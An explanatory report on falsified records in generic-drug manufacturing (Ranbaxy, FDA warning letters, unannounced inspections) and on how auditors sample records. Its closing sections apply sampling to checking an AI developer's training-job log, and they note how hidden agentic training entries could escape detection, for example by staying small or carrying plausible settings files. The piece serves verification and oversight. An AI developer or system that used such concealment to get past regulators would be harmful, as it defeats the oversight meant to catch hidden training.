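According to Fortune's *The latest to claim fraud at generic Lipitor maker Ranbaxy* (2013), the team found that scientists had replaced ingredients with cheaper, lower-quality ones and manipulated test settings. They had also bought brand-name drugs and used them in place of Ranbaxy's own products to win the FDA's approval. A test on such a sample could be accurate but would not measure the drug that Ranbaxy planned to sell.

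In late 2004, Kumar presented the results to a board subcommittee, with the chief executive present. He told them that Ranbaxy had deceived regulators in over 40 countries, with false data on more than 200 products. According to one slide, "elements of data" had been fabricated "to support business needs".

Thakur later said he alerted the authorities because the company failed to correct the problems. In 2007 he filed a confidential lawsuit under a federal law that lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and receive part of any money it recovers. The FDA blocked imports of 30 Ranbaxy drugs in 2008, and in January 2012 the Justice Department placed the company under a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. The criminal case took until 13 May 2013, about eight and a half years after Kumar's presentation and about six years after the lawsuit.

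On that day Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, three under the drug law and four for knowingly making false statements to the FDA (Corporate Crime Reporter, *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*). The company agreed to pay $500 million, of which $150 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture and $350 million settled civil claims (HHS OIG, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*, 2013). Thakur's share was about $49 million (Associated Press, *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty*, 2013). Prosecutors charged no current or former executives, according to Fortune.

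Ranbaxy admitted to less than Kumar had claimed to the board. Florence, Luce and colleagues (2013), in *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*, explain that the company admitted making and selling adulterated drugs from two plants, Paonta Sahib and Dewas. It also admitted failing to file required reports and making false statements to the FDA. The false statements concerned the dates of stability tests, according to Health24's *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013). Because the company pleaded guilty, no criminal trial tested the wider claim about 200 products.

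One of Thakur's lawyers called him the "original source" of the information behind the government's earlier actions. A whistleblower's lawyer has reason to emphasise this, but the account fits how the fraud worked. Regulators in each country had Ranbaxy's submissions, while the company had the raw data, and Thakur's team was the first to compare the two on a large scale.

### What usually gave the records away

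Thakur's team and the FDA's investigators mostly caught falsification by comparing an official record with something else the company had produced, such as a deleted file or a bag of torn paper, and finding that the two did not match. People who falsify a record often change only the version they expect a reviewer to see. Changing every version takes more work and may require help from other departments.

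Investigators most often found mismatches in laboratory computers. Unger Consulting found that virtually all the data-integrity problems in the 2015 letters involved either the computers and software attached to laboratory instruments or a failure to record work as it was done. These computers keep information that analysts may not think about, including file names, creation times and deleted data. Investigators found usable evidence even in the Sun software, which did not log deletions.

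Staff often confirmed what had happened once an investigator showed them the evidence. Ipca's microbiologist, for example, admitted making the false plate only after being asked about the handwriting. Investigators can also learn from an admission whether a gap in the records was an accident, which they often can't tell from a computer file.

Insiders who come forward on their own are rarer in these cases, but they can reveal much more than an inspector who sees one plant for a week or two. At Ranbaxy, Thakur could describe a pattern across dozens of countries. The warning letters may understate the role of insiders, since the FDA has good reason not to mention a confidential tip behind an inspection. The email at Ipca also shows the weakness of reporting only within the company.

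### What the counts measure

Unger Consulting counted 50 warning letters about drug manufacturing practice in 2015. Nineteen followed inspections outside the United States, and 15 of those (79 per cent) cited data-integrity problems. None of the letters about American sites did, so the share for all 50 letters was 30 per cent. Ten of the 15 went to companies in India, two to companies in China, two to companies in the European Union, and one to a company in Thailand.

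Good equivalent figures for 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. Certainty Software, a vendor, reports second-hand that the FDA sent 303 drug warning letters in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 190 the year before, and puts the share with data-integrity issues at 15 per cent. These figures are much weaker evidence than Unger Consulting's list, which names each company and quotes the letters, and they may cover more types of letter. If the 15 per cent applies to all 303, about 45 letters cited data integrity. The share would then have halved since 2015 while the number of such letters tripled, but neither change would show whether drug companies had become more honest.

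The 79 per cent figure is the share of FDA letters about foreign plants that cited data problems. It doesn't measure how many foreign plants falsify records, because the FDA sends these letters to companies where it has found serious problems. The category is also broader than falsification, since it includes weak passwords and missing audit trails. A single letter can also cover several plants, as four of the 15 did.

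The counts also depend on where the FDA looks. Unger Consulting attributes India's large share mainly to the agency's greater focus on India and China, which supply much of America's medicine. In 2014, the FDA was also trying out inspections in India with little or no notice. Within the United States, 27 of the letters sent in 2015 went to compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines to order and were then under unusually heavy scrutiny. The FDA sent no data-integrity letters within the United States that year, but American laboratories may still have had such problems, and the agency has since found trial injections in Illinois.

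The 15 letters also came 6 to 18 months after the inspections, and 14 of them involved at least one inspection in 2014. A total for 2015 therefore mostly reflects where inspectors went the year before, and the false entries they found could be even older. At Sun, for example, investigators in November 2013 found evidence of trial tests from August 2011.

Even with a count of inspections, we wouldn't know how many false records the inspectors missed. Suppose they visit 200 plants and catch 10 that falsify records. If they catch every falsifier, the true rate is 5 per cent. If they catch half, it is 10 per cent, and if they catch a quarter, 20 per cent. We can't tell from the published cases which rate is right, because they include only people who left evidence for an investigator to find. An analyst who changed every copy of a result and told nobody would not appear in any warning letter.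 To estimate the true rate, the FDA would have to inspect plants chosen at random and know how often its investigators overlook a false record.

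## Do unannounced inspections find more than announced ones?

A company that knows when inspectors are coming has time to fill in late entries, empty the waste bins and tell staff what to say. The FDA almost always inspects US drug plants without warning. It has generally announced foreign inspections up to 12 weeks ahead, according to *FDA Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Its Foreign Inspection Program* (2022), from Congress's Government Accountability Office. In the year to September 2023, the FDA announced nearly 90 per cent of its foreign inspections in advance, Fortune (2024) reports.

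The FDA has practical reasons for giving notice. Sweeney (2025), in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*, lists visas, travel, translators, investigators' safety and the high cost of foreign trips. Notice also makes the right records and staff more likely to be available. But several investigators told the GAO that notice makes a plant's ordinary working day harder to observe. At one plant in China, an investigator learned by questioning staff that the company had falsified cleaning reports, annual reviews and batch records specifically for the inspection.

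### The India programme of 2014–2015

Altaf Lal became head of the FDA's India office in June 2013, a month after Ranbaxy's guilty plea. According to Eban's Newsweek article, adapted from *Bottle of Lies*, drug companies were arranging FDA investigators' travel and taking them on golf outings and trips to the Taj Mahal. Hotel staff passed the investigators' itineraries around the industry, and executives from different companies kept in touch through a WhatsApp group.

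Lal proposed giving short notice or none for every inspection in India, and FDA headquarters agreed in December 2013. The GAO describes the new notice period as one business day or less. Lal's colleague Atul Agrawal took over all communication with the visiting investigators. He booked their travel through the American embassy because staff in the FDA's India office had been leaking plans to companies.

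The first visit was to a Ranbaxy plant in northern India that was the source of glass fragments in millions of cholesterol tablets. Agrawal had planned it for a Monday in January 2014 but feared word had got out, so he moved it up to Sunday. Two investigators went straight to the quality-control laboratory and found dozens of workers preparing documents for the next day. Some were backdating forms for training, cleaning and laboratory analysis. A notebook on one desk listed the documents they still had to forge. The FDA later sent the plant a warning letter and blocked its drugs from the American market.

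If the investigators had arrived on Monday, they would probably have found complete forms with plausible dates. The visit is therefore good evidence of how notice can help a company falsify its records, although it involved only one plant, which the FDA already had reason to suspect. Investigators at another plant also found perfect paperwork for sterility tests, but the samples did not exist.

Eban writes that the FDA ended the programme in July 2015 without explanation and told Indian regulators and companies 14 months later that it was returning to advance notice for routine inspections. A spokesperson eventually said that the agency had made the decision after evaluating the pilot. The GAO dates the decision to August 2015 and says the FDA ended the programme because it lacked a sufficient protocol and evaluation criteria, and because the agency still needed to analyse the data. These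 explanations are hard to reconcile, because the FDA could not have finished evaluating the pilot if it still had to analyse the data. Eban points to political pressure to approve more low-cost medicines, but offers no direct evidence that this pressure determined the decision.

The FDA did keep two of the programme's practices. It stopped involving companies in its travel arrangements, and it began briefing investigators before each inspection.

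### The 60 per cent rise

The FDA's most serious inspection result, Official Action Indicated (OAI), means that the agency considers regulatory action warranted. Eban reports that the rate of OAI results rose by almost 60 per cent under the India programme. This is a relative increase, so a rate of 10 per cent would have become about 16 per cent.

Eban's article does not give the actual rates or the number of inspections, so it is hard to rule out chance. If the FDA had recorded 10 OAI results in 100 inspections before the programme and 16 in 100 during it, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in five even if notice made no difference. With the same rates and 300 inspections in each period, it would arise about three times in 100. Eban is also the only source for the figure. It may well be correct, since Eban had roughly 20,000 internal FDA documents to draw on, but the FDA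 does not appear to have published the underlying data.

The programme's design is a bigger problem, because the FDA did not assign plants to short or long notice at random. It gave short notice for all inspections in India, so no Indian plants received long notice during the same months. The obvious comparison is with earlier years, but other things had also changed since then. After Ranbaxy's plea, investigators had good reason to look harder for false data and to visit plants with known problems.

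Officials who review inspections can also change the OAI rate. Between fiscal 2018 and 2020, they downgraded 137 of the 336 foreign inspections (41 per cent) that reached them with an OAI recommendation. A stricter or more lenient review could therefore change the rate even if investigators found the same problems.

Some evidence of falsification can survive weeks of notice. Investigators found Sun Pharmaceutical's deleted test results shortly before the India programme began, when advance notice was still the norm in India. A company can complete a training form over a weekend more easily than it can remove every trace of old tests from its computers.

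The pandemic showed how much the choice of plants can affect the OAI rate. The FDA paused most inspections in March 2020. *FDA’s lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023) summarises a *Health Affairs* study by Cuddy and colleagues of monthly inspection data from 2012 to 2022. In 2022, the FDA carried out 79 per cent fewer foreign inspections and 35 per cent fewer domestic ones than in 2019. In 2019, 9 per cent of foreign inspections and 14 per cent of domestic ones ended in OAI. Both shares doubled in 2021.

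The FDA was announcing its inspections in advance during this period, so surprise cannot explain the increase. The researchers attribute it to the choice of plants, since those the FDA inspected during the pandemic were nearly twice as likely as the others to have a history of problems. The GAO's figures support this explanation. The overall OAI share rose from 13 per cent in fiscal 2019 to 30 per cent in fiscal 2021, but the number of OAI results did not increase. The FDA had mostly stopped visiting plants that were likely to pass. Changing which plants are inspected can therefore produce a larger rise than the one Eban reports, although this doesn't show that it did so in India.

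### The pilot that began in 2022

The FDA began a more careful test in March 2022, in India again and also in China. GAO's *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024) describes the design. An inspection counts as unannounced if the plant gets 72 hours' notice or less, and the notice may be under an hour. Plants in the comparison group get at least eight weeks' notice. The FDA planned about 250 inspections of each kind, in three phases. Its evaluation plan covers the cost and time of each inspection, the problems observed and the investigators' opinions.

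By May 2024, the FDA had begun 114 inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. Across both countries, 110 inspections were unannounced and only 32 were announced. Travel restrictions, a new visa process and Chinese laws on espionage and national security had delayed the work in China.

For safety, the FDA sends two investigators to each unannounced inspection, whereas most of its inspections previously used one. Two people can read more records and search more rooms, so unless the pilot's announced inspections also have two investigators, the FDA will struggle to separate the effect of surprise from the effect of the extra person.

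In April 2023, the FDA completed an internal evaluation of the first phase in India. The lessons the GAO describes are mostly practical. Twice, investigators arrived to find another country's regulator already at the plant. One plant had gone out of business, and staff at another said they were not ready for an inspection. In those last two cases, the investigators went to a different plant the next day.

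The FDA does not appear to have published a comparison of the pilot's two groups as of early December 2026. The pilot was about 61 per cent complete in October 2025, with the evaluation still in progress, according to Sweeney. By March 2026 it was only about 62 per cent complete, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA official*. A December 2022 law gave the pilot $10 million, according to Eglovitch (2023), in *Omnibus spending bill expands FDA’s unannounced foreign inspections pilot*. The law also requires a final report to Congress. Pharmaceutical Processing World gives the deadline as 180 days after the pilot ends, so a slow pilot also delays the report.

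On 6 May 2025, without waiting for the results, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections at foreign plants that make food, essential medicines and other medical products. It also promised clearer rules for investigators on refusing lodging and transport from the companies they inspect. In fiscal 2026, it carried out more unannounced drug inspections in India and China than the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*. This increase shows that the FDA is following its new policy, but it doesn't show what the inspections found.

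The expansion could also make the pilot harder to interpret. If plants come to expect surprise visits, even those that later get eight weeks' notice may keep better records all year. The FDA might then find little difference between the two groups even though its policy was working.

### Are serious problems twice as common abroad?

When it announced the expansion, the FDA said that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones, even though foreign companies receive advance warning. That figure covers everything the agency regulates, including food. For drug plants alone, the GAO found almost no difference between foreign and domestic inspections from fiscal 2018 to 2020. The FDA gave an OAI result to 244 of 2,286 foreign inspections (10.7 per cent) and 203 of 1,812 domestic ones (11.2 per cent).

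The foreign average combines countries with different OAI rates. The rate in India and China was higher than in the United States and the other countries that the FDA inspected most. Smith and Ham (2025), in slides for a workshop in India, report that 13 per cent of Indian plants had OAI as their most recent result at the end of fiscal 2024, the highest share of any region. They add that this result measures a plant's compliance and may not correspond directly to the quality of its drugs.

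None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of advance notice, because the foreign and domestic plants differ in many other ways. Similar OAI rates could mean that foreign plants are as sound as American ones, or that they are worse and advance notice helps them hide it.

The reasons for inspections also vary between countries. FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* for fiscal 2025, which covers both drugs and medical devices, counts 217 inspections in India, of which 31 (14 per cent) followed a complaint or another sign of trouble, compared with 7 of 218 (3 per cent) in China. Inspections made for these reasons are more likely to find problems, which may explain some of the difference between countries.

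### Fewer inspections and fewer investigators

Surprise inspections also compete with routine ones for staff. The FDA carried out 1,671 drug inspections in fiscal 2019 and 1,065 in fiscal 2023, a fall of 36 per cent. In January 2024, it had 4,743 plants to cover. At the 2023 pace, it would need about four and a half years to visit each plant once, even if it never returned early to a problem plant. In China, with 90 inspections and 487 plants, it would need over five years. Inspections increased in fiscal 2024 but remained well below their pre-pandemic level, according to FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time*.

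Long gaps between inspections may lead to worse records. Cuddy and colleagues found that plants complied less well as the time since their last inspection grew. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a regulator should consider how often it inspects as well as whether it gives notice.

The FDA blames the shortfall partly on a lack of investigators. Between October 2021 and June 2024, it hired 105 people into its main pool of about 230 positions and lost 105. Many of those who left took other FDA jobs that involved less travel. New investigators usually need two to three years of experience before they can inspect foreign plants alone, and in June 2024, 36 per cent of the main pool lacked that experience. Investigators who live abroad can make short-notice visits most easily because they don't have to wait for visas, but four of the seven posts in India and seven of the nine in China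 were vacant. By March 2026, the FDA had just over 200 investigators for human and animal drugs and hoped to add about 45.

With so few people, the FDA may have to choose between making unannounced inspections and making more inspections. If an unannounced inspection takes two investigators and an announced one takes one, the same staff can make 100 announced visits or 50 unannounced ones. At an OAI rate of 10 per cent, the announced visits would produce 10 serious findings. If surprise raised the rate by 60 per cent, to 16 per cent, the unannounced visits would produce eight. This calculation leaves out deterrence, which may be the best argument for surprise, and a second investigator might shorten the visit. Still, a higher rate of findings per inspection does not show that the FDA would catch more falsification overall.

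In April 2026, the FDA (2026) also began piloting one-day assessments in several programmes, including food, biologics and clinical research. It had completed about 46 by late April, and most found no problem that called for action. Investigators can stay longer if they see something serious, and some have. The mostly clean results are unsurprising because the FDA does not use these visits for higher-risk or more complex plants. It is still developing measures of how well the visits work. Investigators might notice in one day that samples are missing from an incubator, but the inspection that exposed Ipca's altered clocks lasted five days.

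## How do auditors test records by sampling, and what can a sample miss?

FDA investigators have a few days at a plant and must choose what to look at. The auditors of a listed company have the same problem on a larger scale, because a big company may record millions of transactions a year. They usually use audit sampling, which means testing some of the records to judge the whole set. Testing a few dozen records can be enough to show that errors are uncommon, but it is much less likely to uncover a handful of false entries.

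### What companies must record

The basic record-keeping duty comes from the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which Congress passed after many companies admitted hiding bribes in their accounts. The Act requires every company that reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to keep books and records that reflect its transactions accurately and fairly "in reasonable detail". According to *The FCPA*, a guide from the law blog SEC Actions, this provision has no materiality or intent requirement, so the SEC doesn't have to show that a false entry was large enough to matter to investors or that anybody meant to deceive them. The adulteration rule for drugs is similarly strict.

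The Act also requires internal accounting controls, the procedures that keep the books reliable. These must give reasonable assurance that staff carry out transactions with management's authority and that the company compares its recorded assets with the real ones at reasonable intervals. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, management must also assess in each annual report whether its controls over financial reporting work (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7262*). At larger companies, the outside auditor also gives an opinion on these controls.

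Stockbrokers must also follow SEC Rule 17a-4, which governs how they store their records. From 1997 the rule required them to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. In 2022 the SEC began to also allow ordinary systems whose audit trail is complete enough to recreate the original record. The audit trail exposes changes but doesn't prevent them, and neither method stops a broker from storing a false record.

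### Sampling risk and nonsampling risk

The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, has been in use since 1983 and covers two kinds of test. In a test of controls, the auditor checks whether staff followed a procedure, such as getting approval before a payment, and estimates how often they didn't. In a test of details, the auditor checks the recorded amounts and estimates how much money the company has misstated.

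In either test, the sample may contain proportionately fewer errors than the full set. The PCAOB calls this sampling risk, and a larger sample reduces it. Nonsampling risk covers the other ways of reaching a wrong conclusion, such as choosing an unsuitable test or failing to notice that a document is false. An auditor can test every item and still make these mistakes. Ipca's reviewers, for example, read the audit trails that showed altered clocks and reported nothing critical.

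According to the standard, good planning, supervision and conduct can make nonsampling risk negligible. That seems optimistic if the people who supply the documents are trying to deceive the auditor.

An amendment that takes effect on 15 December 2026 makes small changes to the paragraph on nonsampling risk but leaves the rules on drawing and evaluating samples the same. PCAOB (2024) deleted a reference to an older quality control standard, which it is withdrawing, and shortened "a firm's audit practice" to "a firm's audit". The amendment accompanies QC 1000, a new standard on how audit firms manage the quality of their work. Prickett (2026) reports in *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation comes* that the SEC approved some late changes to QC 1000 in November without moving the date.

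### How much error is tolerable?

Before testing an account, auditors set a tolerable misstatement, which is the largest error the account could contain without making the financial statements materially wrong when combined with errors elsewhere. They then use the sample to estimate the error in the whole account and compare that estimate with the limit, rather than trying to find every mistake.

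In one PCAOB example, an auditor tests every twentieth item in a set of 1,000 and finds overstatements totaling $3,000. The auditor multiplies by 20 to project an overstatement of $60,000 for the whole set. If the tolerable misstatement were $50,000, the account would fail. If the projected error were only $10,000 in a $1 million account, the auditor could be reasonably confident that the true figure was below $50,000. A projection of $45,000 would be too close to the limit, because the true error could easily be somewhat higher than the estimate.

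An auditor who discovers fraud must consider its implications more broadly than one who discovers an unintentional error, even if the amounts are equal. If missing paperwork makes an item impossible to test, the auditor should ordinarily treat the item as a failure in a test of controls. In a test of details, the auditor should consider whether the missing paperwork casts doubt on the honesty of managers or staff.

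### Statistical and judgmental samples

For a statistical sample, the auditor selects items at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the results and measure the sampling risk. For a nonstatistical, or judgmental, sample, the auditor may pick items haphazardly, meaning without a deliberate pattern but also without random numbers, or may evaluate the results by professional judgment. The PCAOB accepts both but expects a judgmental sample to be about as large as a well-designed statistical one, or larger.

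Random selection is easy with a spreadsheet, but many auditors have not used it. For *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) surveyed sampling experts at the four largest accounting firms and two other international firms. For tests of controls, three of the six firms used statistical methods and three used nonstatistical ones. Five allowed haphazard selection, and only one of those five required a larger sample to compensate. The firms' policies may have changed since the survey.

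For tests of details, the confidence levels that the firms used ranged from 30 per cent to 96 per cent. A level of 30 per cent sounds alarmingly low, but an audit doesn't rely on the sample alone. The PCAOB sets out a simple model of how the different kinds of evidence combine:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the overall risk that a serious misstatement goes undetected. IR is the risk that such a misstatement would arise if the company had no controls, and CR is the risk that the company's controls miss it. AP is the risk that the auditor's other tests, such as comparing this year's sales with last year's, miss it, and TD is the risk that the sample misses it. Suppose the auditor wants an AR of 5 per cent and sets IR at 100 per cent (the worst case), CR at 50 per cent and AP at 30 per cent. TD can then be as high as 0.05 ÷ (1.0 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 33 per cent.

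Multiplying the risks treats them as independent, which is reasonable for honest mistakes. It is harder to defend for fraud by senior managers, who can override the controls and also supply the explanations that make odd figures look normal. If the controls in this example gave no protection, the overall risk would be 10 per cent. If the other tests failed as well, it would be 33 per cent.

Audit teams also misread their results. One expert in the survey said that teams sometimes ignore a small error in a sample because they don't realise it might be material once projected to the whole account.

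### The formula for a clean sample

Suppose a fraction *p* of a very large set of records is wrong and an auditor draws *n* of them at random. Each record drawn is right with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* are right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5 per cent of the records are wrong and the auditor draws 59, the probability that the sample contains no wrong records is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 per cent.

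An auditor who draws 59 records and finds no errors can therefore reason as follows. If the error rate were 5 per cent or more, a sample this clean would turn up less than one time in 20. The sample supports a rate below 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. More generally, if β is the risk of being wrong that the auditor will accept, the sample must be large enough that

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ β, which gives *n* ≥ ln β ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

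With *p* = 0.05 and β = 0.05, this gives 58.4, so the sample needs 59 records. The required sample grows quickly as the tolerable error rate falls.

| Tolerable error rate | Records needed at 90% confidence | Records needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.2% | 1,151 | 1,497 |

Auditors use similar numbers. The inputs that Christensen and colleagues collected imply samples of 22 to 59 for tests of controls. The PCAOB gives the example of a sample of 60 with no deviations for a tolerable deviation rate of 5 per cent.

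The confidence level describes how often the method would mislead an auditor facing a bad set of records. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that this company's error rate is below 5 per cent, because that chance also depends on how trustworthy the company was to begin with.

The formula also assumes that the auditor finds nothing wrong. If the true error rate is 5 per cent, a sample of 60 will contain two errors or fewer about 42 per cent of the time, so finding only two is weak evidence that the rate is below 5 per cent. An auditor who allows one error and still wants 95 per cent confidence needs 93 records. Two of the surveyed firms let auditors double the sample after finding a failed control. An expert at another firm said its auditors typically don't, because they would probably find more failures.

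### Ten thousand training jobs

Suppose an AI developer's training record lists 10,000 jobs and 20 of the entries are false. An auditor draws 59 entries at random. Each false entry has a 99.41 per cent chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all 20 stay out is about 0.9941²⁰, or 89 per cent. The auditor therefore has only about an 11 per cent chance of catching at least one.

An auditor who did the test properly could still get a clean result, which would correctly support the conclusion that fewer than 5 per cent of the entries are false. The real figure is 0.2 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false entry, the auditor would need to draw about 1,390 records. (The table gives 1,497 for this error rate because it assumes a much larger set.) If only one entry were false, the auditor would need to draw 9,500 for the same chance.

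In an ordinary audit, 20 wrong entries in 10,000 might be well within the tolerable misstatement. But a regulator checking that a developer had done no agentic reinforcement learning would care about a single hidden job if it had changed the model. The tolerable number of false entries is therefore close to zero, and random sampling is weakest when it has to detect so few.

The 11 per cent figure also assumes that the auditor recognises a false entry on sight. If a job labelled "supervised fine-tuning" comes with a plausible settings file, the auditor may well pass it. If the auditor has an even chance of recognising each false entry, the chance of catching one falls to about 6 per cent in a sample of 59, and from 95 per cent to about 76 per cent in the larger sample of 1,390.

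An auditor can greatly improve the odds of finding a false entry by choosing which group of records to sample. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 jobs ran on machines that were also running sandboxes, and those jobs account for 18 of the 20 false entries. A random sample of 59 records from that group would include at least one false entry about 90 per cent of the time, and a sample of 76 would be enough for 95 per cent. The auditor could also read all 500 records.

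Testing only the 500 jobs that look risky, out of 10,000, depends on the auditor being right about which jobs are risky and on the developer not having altered the information used to select them. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, an auditor who tests only suspicious or unusual items may not project the results to the rest. If the 500 jobs are clean, the auditor has learned little about the other 9,500 and should probably draw a random sample from them too.

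### Sampling in proportion to size

Auditors often target large items with monetary unit sampling, which Christensen and colleagues found to be the dominant statistical method for tests of details. It treats each dollar in an account, rather than each invoice, as a separate item.

For an account of $1 million with a tolerable misstatement of $50,000, or 5 per cent, the formula gives a sample of about 60 dollars, or one in every $16,667. The auditor picks a random dollar within the first $16,667 of the ledger, then selects the invoice containing that dollar and those containing every 16,667th dollar after it. An invoice for $16,667 or more is certain to be selected, while one for $1,000 has about a 6 per cent chance. If the auditor selects a $1,000 invoice and finds that the correct amount was $600, then 40 per cent of the recorded amount was false. The auditor assumes that the same share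 of the $16,667 it represents was false too, and projects an error of about $6,667.

An examiner could sample training jobs in the same way, with processor-hours in place of dollars. If the 20 false entries accounted for 3 per cent of all processor-hours, a random sample of 59 hours would hit at least one of them about 83 per cent of the time. If they accounted for only 0.05 per cent, the chance would be about 3 per cent, which is worse than picking jobs at random. The second case is plausible because agentic training can be small, as it was in Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe.

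Selection by size also lets a dishonest company hide false entries by keeping them small. When the SEC sued the hospital company HealthSouth in 2003, it alleged that accounting staff knew the auditors questioned additions to a facility's fixed assets only above a certain amount, and kept their false additions below it. Monetary unit sampling is less predictable than a fixed threshold, since any dollar can be selected. But an item's chance of selection depends on its recorded size, so the method is better at finding overstatements than understatements. If a developer recorded a 1,500-hour job as a 10-hour job, the entry would be 150 times less likely to be selected.

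### Starting from outside the records

A sample drawn from the record, however large, cannot include a job that the developer left out. The PCAOB warns auditors about this limit and tells them to sample from a source that includes the omitted items. To look for unrecorded sales, an auditor can start from shipping documents and check that each delivery appears in the sales ledger. To look for unrecorded debts to suppliers, the auditor can start from payments made after the end of the year and check whether the company already owed the money at year-end. These are completeness tests, which start from evidence outside the records and check whether the records include the event.

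The set of records an examiner samples from affects what the sample can find. The Apotex laboratory left 6.3 per cent of one test's results out of its official folder. An examiner sampling that folder would never have drawn one of the missing results, even by reading all of it. If the examiner had instead drawn 59 results at random from the full set and looked for each in the official folder, the chance of finding at least one missing would have been 98 per cent.

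A completeness test works only if the outside source is complete. A company that ships goods secretly may not write a shipping document. At the Sun Pharmaceutical plant, the software reused deleted files' numbers, so a check for gaps in the file numbering would have found none. An auditor therefore wants a source that the company did not make and cannot easily alter.

AS 1105 sets out which evidence auditors should generally trust more. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence obtained through someone else, and original documents are better than copies. The company's own information is more reliable when its controls over that information work. Employees' answers to an auditor's questions are never enough on their own to support a conclusion about a control.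 An auditor also can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind, so if a system's logs are doubtful, collecting more logs from that system doesn't resolve the doubt.

The PCAOB staff guidance *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained from External Sources* points out that the most relevant information may not be the most reliable. For a training run, a developer's reward settings would show directly what was rewarded, but the developer could have edited them. A cloud company's bill would be harder to alter, but it might show only that some machines were busy for a week.

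Auditors often receive outside evidence through the company, for example when an employee forwards a bank statement. A newer paragraph of AS 1105 covers such evidence in electronic form and applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025). The auditor must find out where the company got the information and how it handled it, and then either test whether the company modified it or test the controls that should have prevented this. PCAOB (2025) describes the requirement as scalable, so riskier items should receive more checking. Auditors still don't have to be experts in spotting forgeries, but they must do more work if something suggests that a document isn't genuine.

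### Asking the bank and the customer

An auditor can most reliably keep a company from tampering with outside evidence by getting it directly from the source. In a confirmation, the auditor writes to a third party, such as a bank or a customer, and asks it to verify a balance or the terms of a deal. Since 1939, American auditors have had to confirm the money that customers owe a company. PCAOB (2023) traces the requirement to the fraud at McKesson & Robbins, which had reported false inventories and false debts from customers. Its auditors performed other tests but did not write to the customers, and they missed the fraud.

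The current rules, in the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, apply to fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025 and extend the requirement to cash held by third parties. The auditor must choose the items, send the requests and receive the replies without passing them through the company. The auditor may instead look directly at the third party's own information, for example by viewing an account on the bank's secure website. If neither is feasible for customers' debts, the auditor may use documents such as records of later payments and carriers' shipping papers.

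The wording of the request affects how useful the reply is as evidence. A positive request calls for a reply in every case. A negative request calls for a reply only if the recipient disagrees, so the auditor can't tell whether silence means agreement or an unopened letter. Negative requests are therefore not sufficient on their own. On a blank form, the recipient fills in the balance, which makes it harder to agree without checking, but fewer people may return the form because it takes more effort.

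Auditors can find some omissions by asking outside parties to confirm a company's records. A bank asked to confirm a cash balance can also disclose a loan that the company never recorded, and auditors should consider asking about loans and guarantees when the risk warrants it. But they have to know which bank to ask, and they need the respondent to be honest, since a customer helping with a fraud can confirm a fictitious debt.

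Auditors have often done this badly. PCAOB inspectors found cases in which company employees helped to send the requests or receive the replies. In several enforcement cases involving widespread fraud, the SEC alleged failures in confirmation procedures that might have exposed the fraud if done properly. The PCAOB also cites a newspaper report that the auditors of Wirecard, a German payments company, may have failed to confirm cash directly with a bank in Singapore. These cases come from investigations of audits that had already gone wrong, so they don't show how often confirmation fails in general. They do suggest that confirmation offers little protection if the auditor lets the company handle the requests or replies.

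### Testing every record

Software now allows auditors to test some sets of records in full. A typical test matches every invoice to an order and a delivery note and lists those that don't agree. Under AS 1105, examining every item may be appropriate when software can test them all, when there are only a few very large items, or when a sample could not address a serious risk. On 12 June 2024, the PCAOB adopted further amendments on using software to analyse electronic information, which SEC (2024) published for comment.

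Testing every entry eliminates sampling risk, but someone still has to investigate the exceptions. Suppose a program checks all 10,000 training-job entries and flags 18 of the 20 false ones, along with 1 per cent of the genuine ones. The auditor would have 118 entries to examine, far fewer than the 1,390 in the random sample. If the program flagged 10 per cent of the genuine entries, the auditor would have 1,016 to examine, and fewer than one in 50 would be false. These rates are assumptions, and a developer who knew what the program checked could write false entries to pass it. The test would also miss jobs that were never recorded, unless the auditor compared the record with a list of jobs from another source.

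Digit-frequency tests check for a pattern across the whole set. In many collections of numbers that range over several powers of ten, small first digits are more common than large ones. Under Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30.1 per cent begin with 1 and 4.6 per cent with 9. For example, a quantity that grows at a steady percentage rate has to double to get from 100 to 200 but grow by only about 11 per cent to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends much longer on numbers that begin with 1. People who invent figures tend not to reproduce this pattern.

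Some evidence suggests that the test picks up real misstatements. Amiram, Bozanic and Rouen (2015), in *Financial Statement Errors*, found that companies' corrected accounts followed Benford's law more closely than the misstated versions for the same year. They also found that a poor fit helped predict which companies the SEC would later take action against for misstatements. That makes the test useful for choosing which accounts to examine, but a poor fit can have an innocent cause. For example, the law doesn't apply to numbers confined to a narrow range. If a laboratory's tablets all contain between 95 and 105 per cent of the labelled amount, the figures it reports will begin only with 9 or 1.

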